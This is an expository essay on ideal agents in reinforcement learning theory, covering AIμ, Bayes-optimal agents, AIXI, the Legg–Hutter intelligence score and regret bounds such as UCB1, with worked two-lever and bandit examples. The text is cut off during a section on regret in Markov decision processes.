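# The optimal agent as a benchmark: comparing real learners with ideal agents that cannot be built

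## Ideal agents and what each of them bounds

Theorists of learning and decision-making define an ideal agent by how well it acts, without specifying how to build it. One kind knows exactly how its environment responds to each action and always takes the best one. Another starts without that knowledge and reasons flawlessly about every environment that a computer program could generate. Theorists use these agents as benchmarks by measuring a real learner's regret, which is the reward the ideal agent would collect minus the reward the learner collects. What a given amount of regret shows about the learner depends on the choice of ideal agent, and theorists disagree about which to use.

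### The loop between agent and environment

Most of this work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. The doctoral thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) sets out the definitions in a very general form. At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. For a robot, the actions are motor movements and the observations are camera data; the reward might come from a human supervisor. The history $h_{<t}$ is the record of all actions and percepts before step $t$.

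The environment is everything outside the agent. Formally, it is a rule, $\mu(e_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t)$, that gives the probability of each next percept, given the history and the agent's latest action. The rule can depend on the whole history, so the environment may change over time or react to something the agent did long ago. A policy is a rule, $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$, that gives the probability of each next action after every possible history. Theorists rarely distinguish an agent from its policy, since nothing else about the agent affects the reward it receives. This set-up places the agent outside its environment. Leike considers that accurate for a program that plays chess, but often false for a machine whose processor is part of the physical world it acts on.

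The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect from a given history on, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\Big], \qquad \Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything that might happen when policy $\pi$ acts in environment $\mu$. Without the discount weights $\gamma_k$, a sum of rewards over an unlimited future may be infinite. The weights are never negative and their total is finite. Dividing by the remaining weight $\Gamma_t$ keeps every value between 0 and 1. The most common choice is geometric, $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$ with $\gamma < 1$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the next 29 steps carry more than 95 per cent of the remaining weight. An agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps fits the same formula,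 with equal weights for the first $m$ steps and zero weight after that.

When the agent does not know which environment it is in, we also need an environment class and a prior. An environment class, $\mathcal{M} = \{\nu_1, \nu_2, \dots\}$, is the set of environments the agent might be in. The simplest class contains the multi-armed bandits, rows of slot machines in which the next reward depends only on the lever just pulled. A wider class contains the Markov decision processes, in which the latest observation contains all the relevant information about the past. Most Atari video games qualify if the observation combines the last four frames. The class of all computable environments, those whose probabilities some program can calculate, is wider still. A claim about a wider class covers more cases and is harder to establish. A prior is a set of weights over the class, $w(\nu) > 0$ with $\sum_{\nu}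 w(\nu) = 1$, that expresses how plausible each environment is before the agent has seen anything.

### The informed agent

The informed agent, which Hutter named AIμ, knows the true environment $\mu$ and follows a policy that is optimal for it. That policy attains the highest possible value,

$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) = \max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}),$$

after every history, including histories that its own earlier choices would never have produced. With finitely many actions and percepts, bounded rewards and a finite total of discount weights, such a policy always exists, though there may be several that tie.

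Hutter presented this agent in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) and commented that there was "nothing remarkable or new" in it, since it restates the core of sequential decision theory. The agent searches a tree. For each action it could take, it lists the percepts that might follow, with their probabilities; for each of those percepts it lists the next possible actions, and so on to the end of its lifetime. It then works backwards from the last step, averaging over the possible percepts and taking the maximum over its own actions.

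An informed agent knows how its environment works but cannot foresee chance outcomes. At a roulette table, it knows the odds of every number but not which number will come next. If it guesses ten flips of a fair coin and receives a reward of 1 for each correct guess, it earns 5 on average, the same as any other player. Another player might beat that average by luck, for example by guessing eight flips correctly, but would not beat it in expectation.

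### The Bayes-optimal agent and AIXI

An agent that does not know $\mu$ can still be optimal in another sense. It can average over the class. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) has the definition in two short steps. The first combines all the environments into a single mixture, weighted by the prior:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$$

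Here $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ is the probability that environment $\nu$ produces the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. The Bayes-optimal agent follows a policy that is optimal in the mixture $\xi$. As percepts come in, Bayes' rule moves weight towards the environments that made those percepts likely, and the agent plans with the updated weights.

The agent needs no separate instruction to explore. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, explains that an action that settles a doubt raises the rewards the agent can expect later, so the calculation of expected reward already includes this benefit. Once the agent is sure enough, the benefit disappears and it stops exploring. An experiment has no such benefit if its result would not change what the agent does.

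AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent under a particular prior over a very large class. The universal prior gives each computable environment a weight that shrinks with the length of its description,

$$w(\nu) \propto 2^{-K(\nu)},$$

where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\nu$. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs a 110-bit program starts with about a thousandth of the weight of one that needs 100 bits. The lengths depend on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal machine that runs the programs, so AIXI is really a family of agents with one member or more for each machine. (The exact class is somewhat wider than the computable environments: it also admits environments whose probabilities a program can only approach from below.)

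Hutter's 2000 paper built AIXI by combining two older theories. Sequential decision theory gives the best action when the environment is known. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, predicts sequences from an unknown computable source by weighting all programs by their length. Hutter extended Solomonoff's weighting to environments that respond to actions and substituted the result for the known $\mu$ in the formula for AIμ. His book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) gave the theory its full mathematical treatment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that AIXI is regarded as a theoretical gold standard for a single learning agent, because the environments it considers are arguably the most general ones. *A Model-Free Universal AI* applies the name "AIXI" to the Bayes-optimal agent for any countable class of environments, but Hutter, like most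 writers, reserves it for the agent that uses the universal prior.

### Regret, and an example with two levers

Regret turns the comparison with an ideal into a number. Leike defines the regret of a policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ over $m$ steps as the expected reward of the best informed policy minus the expected reward of $\pi$:

$$R_m(\pi, \mu) = \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\Big]$$

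The policy $\pi'$ on the left is the comparator. The maximum runs over all policies, so regret is never negative.

As an example, suppose an agent has ten pulls on a machine with two levers, and all pulls count equally. In world 1, lever A always pays 1 and lever B pays 0. In world 2, the payments are reversed. The prior gives world 1 a weight of 0.75 and world 2 a weight of 0.25.

The informed agent knows which world it is in, so it pulls the right lever ten times and earns 10. An agent without that knowledge must choose its first pull from the prior alone. In the mixture, lever A pays with probability 0.75, so the Bayes-optimal agent starts there. It learns from the result which world it is in, then stays with A if A paid and otherwise switches to B for the remaining nine pulls. It earns 10 in world 1 and 9 in world 2, for an average of $0.75 \times 10 + 0.25 \times 9 = 9.75$. The alternatives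 perform as follows.

| Policy | Reward in world 1 | Reward in world 2 | Average under the prior | Regret in world 1 | Regret in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed agent | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A first, then the lever that pays | 10 | 9 | 9.75 | 0 | 1 |
| B first, then the lever that pays | 9 | 10 | 9.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Fair coin for the first pull, then the lever that pays | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
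| A ten times | 10 | 0 | 7.5 | 0 | 10 |

The top row combines two policies, "always A" in world 1 and "always B" in world 2. They differ from the first pull, so only someone who already knows which world it is can choose the right one. No single policy has zero regret in both worlds. If a policy pulls A first with probability $p$, its regret is at least $1-p$ in world 1 and at least $p$ in world 2, so the two regrets sum to at least 1 for any $p$. An agent can choose how to divide this minimum loss between the worlds, but it cannot avoid it.

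Regret weights all rewards equally, but the informed agent AIμ may discount later ones, so the comparator in the regret formula may not be AIμ. For example, a known environment might offer a single choice at the start between a reward of 1 now with nothing afterwards and nothing now with 0.9 at every later step. An agent with geometric discounting at $\gamma = 0.5$ puts half its weight on the first step. It values the immediate reward at 0.5 and the later stream at 0.45, so it takes the immediate reward. Over 100 steps it collects 1 when 89.1 was available, a regret of 88.1, even though it knew the environment and chose optimally under its own discounting. Leike proves that, under mild conditions on the discounting, this gap becomes negligible per step if the environment lets an agent recover from earlier choices. In the two-lever example, all ten pulls count equally, so discounting creates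 no such gap.

### Two upper bounds

The informed agent's 10 is the most any agent can expect to earn in a given world. The Bayes-optimal agent's 9.75 is the most an agent can expect to earn on average over the two worlds if it cannot tell them apart beforehand and so must use the same policy in both.

The general relation takes two steps to derive. A policy's value in the mixture equals the weighted average of its values in the separate environments, and by definition no policy does better in the mixture than the Bayes-optimal one. The Bayes-optimal policy, in turn, earns at most $V^{*}_{\nu}$ in each separate environment $\nu$, so its average cannot exceed the average of those maxima. At the start of the agent's life, therefore, for every policy $\pi$,

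$$\sum_{\nu} w(\nu) V^{\pi}_{\nu} \;\le\; V^{*}_{\xi} \;\le\; \sum_{\nu} w(\nu) V^{*}_{\nu}.$$

Over the ten pulls, the middle term is a total reward of 9.75 and the right-hand term is 10. The difference of 0.25 is the most a reliable tip about the world would be worth before the first pull. It is also the smallest average regret any agent without the tip can have. The two ceilings are equal only when one policy is optimal in every environment of the class. For example, if lever A gave a reward of 1 in both worlds and only lever B varied, the tip would be worthless.

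*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), a later introduction to the theory, interprets the gap in roughly this way. If we regard AIXI as optimal by construction, theorems that compare it with AIμ measure how much harder it becomes to act when $\mu$ is unknown, and are no longer tests that AIXI might fail.

Other agents can earn more than the Bayes-optimal agent in a single world. In world 2 the Bayes-optimal agent earns 9, while an agent that arbitrarily starts with lever B earns 10. Genewein and colleagues likewise explain that some agents earn more than AIXI in particular environments, but none earns more on average under the universal prior. That average is the Legg–Hutter score, a proposed measure of intelligence. The Bayes-optimal average also depends on the prior. If world 1 had a weight of 0.4, the best uninformed agent would pull B first and average 9.6, even though the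 machines were the same. By contrast, the informed agent earns 10 in each world whatever the prior.

The gap between the two agents depends on what counts as the environment. Hutter notes that a probability distribution over environments can describe either a world that is itself random or someone's uncertainty about a fixed world. Suppose a casino employee spins a wheel each morning and sets up world 1 on three days out of four. If the environment includes the wheel, an agent that knows this practice knows the environment's true rule. The best it can do is pull A first and average 9.75, so the Bayes-optimal agent is the informed agent. If the environment is only today's machine, already set, the informed agent earns 10 and the Bayes-optimal agent has an expected regret of 0.25. The Bayes-optimal agent's pulls and payments are the same under both descriptions, so a regret figure means little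 unless one specifies what the comparator knows.

### Three ways of being out of reach

People often call all these ideals unattainable, but the obstacle is not the same in each case.

Sometimes the agent lacks the knowledge to follow the ideal policy. In world 2, the informed agent's policy is a one-line program, "pull B", which any machine could run. The uninformed agent cannot follow it because it has no grounds for choosing "pull B" over "pull A". In a list of proposed notions of optimality and their defects, Leike notes that following the informed agent's policy would require knowing the true environment in advance.

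Sometimes an agent has all the knowledge it needs but not enough computing time. A chess program, for example, has the complete rules and could in principle search every line of play to the end. Hutter shows that AIμ is computable whenever $\mu$ is computable and the actions, percepts and lifetime are all finite, but the search tree grows exponentially with the number of steps. With two actions and two percepts per step, ten steps give about a million complete histories, and fifty steps give about $10^{30}$. AIXI*tl*, Hutter's cut-down version of AIXI, considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per cycle. But its own running time grows in proportion to $t \cdot 2^l$, so a limit of 100 bits already multiplies $t$ by about $10^{30}$.

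Some ideal agents, such as AIXI, cannot be implemented exactly by any program. AIXI needs no knowledge of the true environment, since its prior covers every computable one. But to calculate its weights exactly, a program would have to establish what every other program eventually outputs, and no program can decide in general whether another will ever finish. More memory or a faster processor would not help. Incomputability has degrees, however, and some weakened versions of AIXI are easier to approximate than AIXI itself.

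The obstacles call for different remedies. The two-lever agent learns what it was missing from a single pull, and in more forgiving environments more experience has the same effect more slowly. Faster machines and better algorithms ease a limit on computing time. If no program for the ideal exists, designers have to choose another target. Some ideal agents can be built. The Bayes-optimal agent for the two levers can be described in one sentence, and for multi-armed bandits in general, John Gittins found a method in 1979 that computes the Bayes-optimal choice from one number per lever. Whether a Bayes-optimal agent is attainable depends on the class of environments and the prior.

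### Why define an agent that nobody can build

The usual reason for defining an ideal agent that cannot be built is that one has to say what success is before asking how to reach it. Hutter imagines a programmer with unlimited computing power. Perfect chess would be trivial for this programmer, because the rules determine what a perfect move is and exhaustive search would find it. Driving a car or surviving in nature would still not be trivial, because nobody has stated those problems precisely enough to say what the search should look for. Leike adds predicting the stock market and babysitting a nephew to the list. AIXI is a proposal for how to state such problems precisely. When Hutter wrote in 2000 that it "formally" solves the problem of acting in an unknown environment, he meant that it defines the solution rigorously and uniquely, which leaves open whether anyone can compute it.

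Even the two-lever example needs such a definition. Leike states the general problem of reinforcement learning as choosing a policy that earns as much as possible in any environment of a class, and he deliberately leaves open how to weigh a gain in one environment against a loss in another. Pulling A first is better in world 1 and pulling B first is better in world 2, so choosing a policy requires a rule for trading the two off. One such rule is to weight the worlds by a prior, and another is to minimise the worst-case regret. Under the prior, lever A is the better choice, while the fair coin minimises worst-case regret, with a regret of at most 0.5 in either world.

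Defining success is far from having a method for achieving it. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter himself, compare the theory of AIXI to thermodynamics, which physicists understand well but which does not provide a design for a combustion engine. They also grant that the theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI.

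## The case for an ideal agent as the top of a scale of intelligence

AIXI earns more reward than any other agent, on average over all computable environments. Hutter and his doctoral student Shane Legg proposed measuring every agent's intelligence by this average reward. AIXI is then at the top of the scale, and people and machines are somewhere below it.

### From a definition in words to a score

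Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition: intelligence is an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this exact, they let rewards stand for goals, since an environment can pay out for winning a game or for anything else its designer chooses. They take "a wide range" to mean every computable environment. There are infinitely many of these, so equal weights are impossible, and each environment gets its weight from the universal prior. The Legg–Hutter score of a policy $\pi$ is

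$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\nu},$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the policy's value in environment $\nu$ at the start of its life and $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\nu$.

The original version has no discounting, because a fixed discount rate would limit how far ahead an agent needs to look, and any limit is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Leike uses a more general version that allows any prior and explicit discounting, and the results below on the range of scores are his.

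The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter consider this preference part of intelligence. For example, when an intelligence test gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next value is 58, and a candidate who gave that answer would lose the mark.

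Legg and Hutter also distinguish intelligence from success. In one example, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks of each one, "Yes or No?" The player keeps the note after a "Yes" and loses it after a "No". By round 13 any sensible player says "Yes" every time, unaware that the questioner will shoot anyone who says it in that round. A dim player who never noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive. They still call "Yes" the intelligent answer because everything the player has seen supports it, though an agent who knew of the danger would say "No". They therefore rank agents by their average performance over many environments, where one lucky escape counts for little.

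*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without it, the environments must be weighted on some other basis. Any average over an infinite list of environments must favour some of them heavily, and a different choice of weights can produce a different ranking with a different agent at the top.

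### Where some simple agents fall

The two-lever machine is a small example of the scale, and it shows that an agent that is ideal for one environment can rank well below the top. The policy "always A" is perfect in world 1 but averages only 7.5 over the two worlds, while the Bayes-optimal agent averages 9.75.

Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, very low for the same reason. It excels in one fairly complex environment and fails in many simpler ones. They place it below a simple learner that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation, follows the table 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. This learner ranks above an agent that always acts at random.

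Better memory and planning raise the score further. Suppose an environment gives a reward only when the agent changes its action from one step to the next. The elementary learner cannot exploit this because its table does not record its last action, but a learner that tracks the last two steps can. In another environment, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide gets a small reward for resting and none for climbing, but sliding down earns sixteen times the reward for one step of rest. An agent that considers only the next reward will mostly stay at the bottom, while one that plans two steps ahead will climb.

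Legg and Hutter base this ranking on which regularities each agent can exploit, without calculating any scores. They concede that this method can rarely rank more complicated agents. They do not know where a human would rank, but suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses.

### Why the Bayes-optimal agent comes first

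The proof that no agent scores higher is short. A policy's average value over the environments equals its value in the mixture $\xi$, so the score is exactly what the Bayes-optimal agent maximises:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = V^{\pi}_{\xi} \le V^{*}_{\xi}.$$

The result requires the agent and the score to use the same prior, the same environment class and the same treatment of later rewards.

Legg and Hutter explain that they derived the score from an earlier ordering of agents, which Hutter had constructed to match AIXI's equations. AIXI's first place is therefore not independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent. Their case depends on the steps from the informal definition to the formula. Anyone who accepts the definition and each step must also accept AIXI as the top of the scale.

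Leike shows that every score lies strictly between 0 and 1. The class of computable environments includes a "heaven" that gives a reward of 1 at every step and a "hell" that always gives 0, whatever the agent does. If each had a weight of 0.01, no agent could score below 0.01 or above 0.99. An agent that reasons as well as AIXI but tries to minimise its reward gets the lowest possible score. Scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, since swapping high and low rewards turns one task into the other. An agent that acts at random scores somewhere in between, and exactly one half under a suitably symmetric prior.

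### How close a computable agent can come

No computable policy reaches the maximum score, but Leike proves that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to it. For any policy and any margin $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a computable policy whose score differs from that policy's by less than $\varepsilon$.

To come close to AIXI, a policy can use a lookup table of AIXI's first moves. Because the discount weights have a finite total, rewards beyond some step $m$ contribute less than $\varepsilon$ to the score. The table lists AIXI's action for every history it could meet in the first $m$ steps. After that, the policy repeats a single arbitrary action for ever. The table is finite, so a program can store it. (To imitate a policy that randomises, the program stores its probabilities rounded to nearby fractions, which adds a small error.)

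With geometric discounting at $\gamma = 0.9$, the first 44 steps carry just over 99 per cent of the weight. A policy that looks up AIXI's first 44 moves in a table therefore scores within 0.01 of the maximum. The table needs about 18 trillion entries if each step has only two possible percepts, and more than $10^{103}$ if each percept is a byte, with 256 possible values.

Filling in the table is a bigger obstacle than its size, because there is no general procedure for computing AIXI's choices. Some program prints the correct table, as is true of any finite table, but Leike's proof does not identify which one. The policy would also be useless after step 44. It scores well only because the discounting gives almost no weight to anything that happens later.

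The theorem does show that the ceiling is tight, meaning that no lower number bounds the scores of all computable agents. It also follows that there is no best computable agent, since for any computable agent, another one scores higher.

### What a predictor loses by not knowing the truth

A high score under the universal prior does not measure how far an agent falls short of the informed agent in a particular environment. For prediction, this shortfall can be worked out directly. A predictor guesses each symbol of a sequence before seeing it, and its guesses do not affect what comes next. The informed predictor knows the true probabilities $\mu$ and always guesses the most likely symbol. Solomonoff induction, which AIXI extends, guesses from the universal mixture $\xi$.

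Suppose the informed predictor makes $E$ errors on average over some number of guesses. Hutter gives an upper limit on how many more errors Solomonoff induction makes on average:

$$2\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu) + 2\sqrt{E \cdot \ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)}$$

The total is thus at most $E + O(\sqrt{E})$, where the constant in the $O$ term depends on the complexity of the environment. The central result of *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* was a bound of this form with slightly different constants, and *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* proves it for sequences with more than two symbols. The next table shows how much the constant in the $O$ term matters.

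| Errors by the informed predictor | Most extra errors if $K(\mu)$ = 100 bits | Most extra errors if $K(\mu)$ = 10,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 139 | 13,863 |
| 10,000 | 1,804 | 30,514 |
| 1,000,000 | 16,790 | 180,374 |

In the simpler environment, the extra errors drop from 18 per cent of the informed predictor's total to under 2 per cent as that total grows from ten thousand to a million. In the more complex one, Solomonoff induction might make forty thousand errors by the time the informed predictor has made ten thousand, so the guarantee becomes useful there only after much more experience.

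In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) explains the main step behind such results. The mixture $\xi$ gives the true environment $\mu$ a weight of $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so the probability it assigns to any sequence is at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times the true probability. This limits its total prediction error. For binary sequences, Solomonoff proved that the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over an infinite future, are at most $\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}K(\mu)$ on average. If $K(\mu)$ is 100 bits, the limit is about 34.7, which allows the predicted probabilities to be wrong by 0.1 at about 3,466 steps on average.

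Hutter says that no similar bound can hold for agents that act. In one of his examples, only one of a very large number of actions earns a reward. A combination lock with a million settings poses the same problem. An agent that knows the combination opens the lock on the first attempt, but one that doesn't may fail 999,999 times. Specifying one setting in a million takes only about 20 bits. Even if describing the rest of the lock took another 100 bits, a predictor facing a sequence with a complexity of 120 bits would make at most 166 errors on average when the informed predictor made none.

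The difference is that a predictor sees the correct symbol after every wrong guess, whereas an agent that tries a wrong combination rules out only that one. Hutter does not count these failures as a flaw in AIXI, since any agent without prior knowledge of the combination faces the same problem. But they do limit what AIXI's place at the top of the scale guarantees, because the best agent on average may still do far worse in a simple environment than an agent that already knows that environment.

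### AIXI as a ceiling on superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, apply the scale to future AI systems. The third version of their report, dated 11 November 2026, describes human-level artificial general intelligence as a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. They require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. AIXI is the theoretical end point beyond both.

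A ceiling on intelligence is appealing because it does not depend on how anyone builds the system. Forecasters usually extrapolate from today's models, but superintelligence might turn out very different from what they project. AIXI has to learn from evidence like any other agent, so its performance sets an upper limit on how much any agent can learn, on average, from a given amount of data. Genewein and colleagues use this to argue that a superintelligence would not be omniscient. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell from the theoretical and physical limits they list whether it could do a particular thing, such as "curing" ageing.

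They also say that because AIXI is a learning algorithm, it should be compared with a language model's architecture together with its training algorithm, and that the test should count performance over the whole period of learning. A trained model has already seen an enormous amount of data, so anyone who compares it with AIXI should give AIXI the same data first. In the example of the two levers, a model trained on records from world 2 will pull B first and earn 10, one more than the Bayes-optimal agent that starts from the prior. If that agent could study the same records, it would also pull B first.

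Even after a fair start, AIXI will not necessarily do best on every task. Genewein and colleagues note that a more specialised algorithm, such as a large transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models), may do better on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI is guaranteed to overtake it eventually as the set broadens towards all computable tasks. The claim that AIXI is the upper limit is therefore difficult to test, because any benchmark we can run covers a limited set of tasks, and a specialised system could beat AIXI on those tasks without contradicting the theory.

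Critics may also object that performance across all computable worlds is the wrong measure for systems meant to be useful in ours. Genewein and colleagues list this among the theory's shortcomings, along with the fact that AIXI lies outside the class of environments it considers. They warn that strictly limiting the measure to tasks of current or future human interest would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, and mention a softer, probabilistic restriction as the alternative. They describe their own use of the score as "not literal".

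### The case for assuming unlimited computing power

Theorists sometimes call the study of agents with unlimited computing power unbounded analysis. Its defenders can argue that a problem must be stated before it can be solved, and also that a definition of intelligence doesn't have to serve as a test for it. Legg and Hutter compare intelligence to randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind, although nobody can check for every regularity. If they defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter conclude that one should define intelligence in the strongest and cleanest way possible and then look for better tests of it. Legg and Veness (2011) looked for such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and acknowledged that a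 practical one is hard to build because the score is incomputable.

Removing the computational limit also isolates the difficulties caused by missing information. An agent facing the combination lock, for example, fails repeatedly no matter how fast it computes.

Another defence of the ideal is that it connects methods practitioners developed separately. Legg shows that replacing the universal prior with a computable one turns Solomonoff induction into ordinary Bayesian inference. If all models have equal complexity, it leads to a standard method that selects the single most probable model. He also hoped that incomputable theories would someday guide researchers towards powerful algorithms, but wrote in 2008 that the practical methods derived from them had been "a mere shadow of their original founding theory".

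Genewein and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. Algorithms that approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power already exist, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains. They see more promise in how companies train language models. A model that learns to predict vast amounts of text also learns to compress it, which they interpret as a resource-limited approximation to universal prediction. Adding explicit search and planning would bring the system closer to AIXI's design. They consider this some support for the idea that current methods could reach superintelligence, but they call the arguments incomplete and inconclusive and note that today's models still have trouble with continual learning and robust planning.

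## The case for measuring regret against the informed agent

A learner can do well on average across all computable environments and still fail completely in one of them. Learning theorists therefore want a guarantee for each environment separately. They fix an environment class, such as all slot machines with ten levers, and look for a learner whose regret against the informed agent stays low in every environment in the class. Theorists can use the informed agent in their analysis even though no learner can copy it from the start.

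Regret against the informed agent is almost never zero, so theorists look at how fast it grows. If it grows in proportion to the number of steps, the average loss per step from the learner's initial ignorance never disappears. If regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of steps, this average shrinks towards zero over a long enough life.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a practical reason to aim for low regret. Finding the Bayes-optimal policy usually takes an infeasible amount of computing, while several well-known algorithms achieve low regret. A theorem about all low-regret policies therefore applies to agents that someone could build. Aiming for low regret is also compatible with aiming for Bayes-optimality. If some family of policies can bring regret to zero in every environment of a countable class as the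 agent's horizon lengthens, the Bayes-optimal policies also do so, provided the prior gives every environment some weight.

### Two arms and a million pulls

The multi-armed bandit is the simplest case that can be followed from start to finish. The learner does not know the average payoffs of the levers, or arms. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a rule called UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"), which assumes only that every payoff lies between 0 and 1. UCB1 pulls each arm once. At every later step $t$ it calculates an index for each arm $j$,

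$$\bar{x}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_j}},$$

and pulls the arm with the highest index. Here $\bar{x}_j$ is the arm's average payoff so far and $n_j$ is the number of times the learner has pulled it. The square root is a margin of error, so the index is an optimistic estimate of what the arm might really pay.

An arm can have a high index because it has given high rewards or because the learner has rarely pulled it. If the index was too optimistic, pulling the arm narrows the margin and lowers the index. The index of a neglected arm rises slowly with $\ln t$, so the learner eventually returns to an arm whose first few rewards happened to be low.

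Suppose a bad arm pays $\Delta$ less on average than the best one. UCB1 prefers the bad arm only if at least one of these things is true:

- the best arm's average has fallen below its true mean by at least its margin;
- the bad arm's average has risen above its true mean by at least its margin;
- the bad arm's margin is still wider than $\Delta/2$.

Misleading averages are rare. For given numbers of pulls, each has a probability of at most $t^{-4}$, and adding up these probabilities over all steps and all possible numbers of pulls gives at most $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.3, extra pulls of the bad arm, however long the learner plays. The margin takes longer to shrink. Over $T$ steps it is at most $\sqrt{2\ln T/n}$ after $n$ pulls, which equals $\Delta/2$ when $n = 8\ln T/\Delta^2$. The expected number of pulls of the bad arm is therefore at most

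$$\frac{8 \ln T}{\Delta^2} + 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}.$$

Each of these pulls adds $\Delta$ to the regret, so the bad arm contributes at most $8\ln T/\Delta$, plus a small constant. With several bad arms, the contributions add up.

Now suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5, so that $\Delta = 0.1$. On average over a million pulls, the informed agent collects a reward of 600,000, and UCB1 pulls the worse arm at most about 11,050 times. The logarithmic part of UCB1's regret bound is about 1,105, and the constant part is less than 0.5. The table compares this bound with the regret of a learner that always pulls the worse arm and of one that acts at random on 10 per cent of its pulls, as the simple learner in Legg and Hutter's ranking does.

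| Pulls | Most that UCB1 loses, by the bound | Loss from always pulling the worse arm | Least that a learner loses with 10 per cent random pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 553 | 100 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 737 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,106 | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,658 | 100,000,000 | 5,000,000 |

The bound is useless at a thousand pulls, since even the worst possible learner loses only 100, but it is very strong by a billion. The learner with constant random exploration may do well early on, but its regret grows in proportion to time because it keeps testing the worse arm long after there is enough evidence to rule it out.

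Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that, in the long run, a learner that does well on every set of arms must pull each bad arm at least $\ln T / D(p\|p^*)$ times, where $D(p\|p^*)$ measures how distinguishable the bad arm's payoffs are from the best arm's. The condition excludes a learner that always pulls one arm, which has no regret when that arm happens to be the best. For our two arms, the bound is about 677 pulls of the worse arm in a million, or a regret of about 68. Comparing learners with an informed agent that loses nothing is useful, even if it seems unfair, because the lower bound shows how much of the shortfall comes from ignorance that no learner could have avoided. UCB1's guarantee is about 16 times the lower bound. Auer and colleagues also give a more complicated rule, UCB2, whose leading term comes arbitrarily close to 69 in this example, but whose constant is larger.

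The bound $8\ln T/\Delta$ becomes very large when $\Delta$ is tiny, but each mistake then loses only $\Delta$, so the total loss cannot exceed $\Delta T$. For a million pulls, the two limits are equal at a gap of about 0.0105, where both allow a regret of about 10,500. In general, they are equal at a regret of $\sqrt{8T\ln T}$, so a guarantee that has to hold for every possible gap grows roughly with the square root of time.

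### When actions have consequences

In a bandit problem, a bad pull reduces one payoff and leaves the arms unchanged. In a Markov decision process (MDP), an action also affects the agent's next state. An MDP has $S$ states and $A$ actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ yields a random reward with mean $\bar{r}(s,a)$ and leads to each state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$. These means and probabilities stay fixed.

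Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) extended the optimistic approach to MDPs in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. They weight all rewards equally and credit the informed agent with $\rho^*$ per step, the highest long-run average reward that any policy attains. The regret over $T$ steps is $T\rho^*$ minus the learner's total reward. This slightly simplifies the earlier definition, which used the best expected total over $T$ steps. That total differs from $T\rho^*$ by at most an amount on the order of the MDP's diameter.

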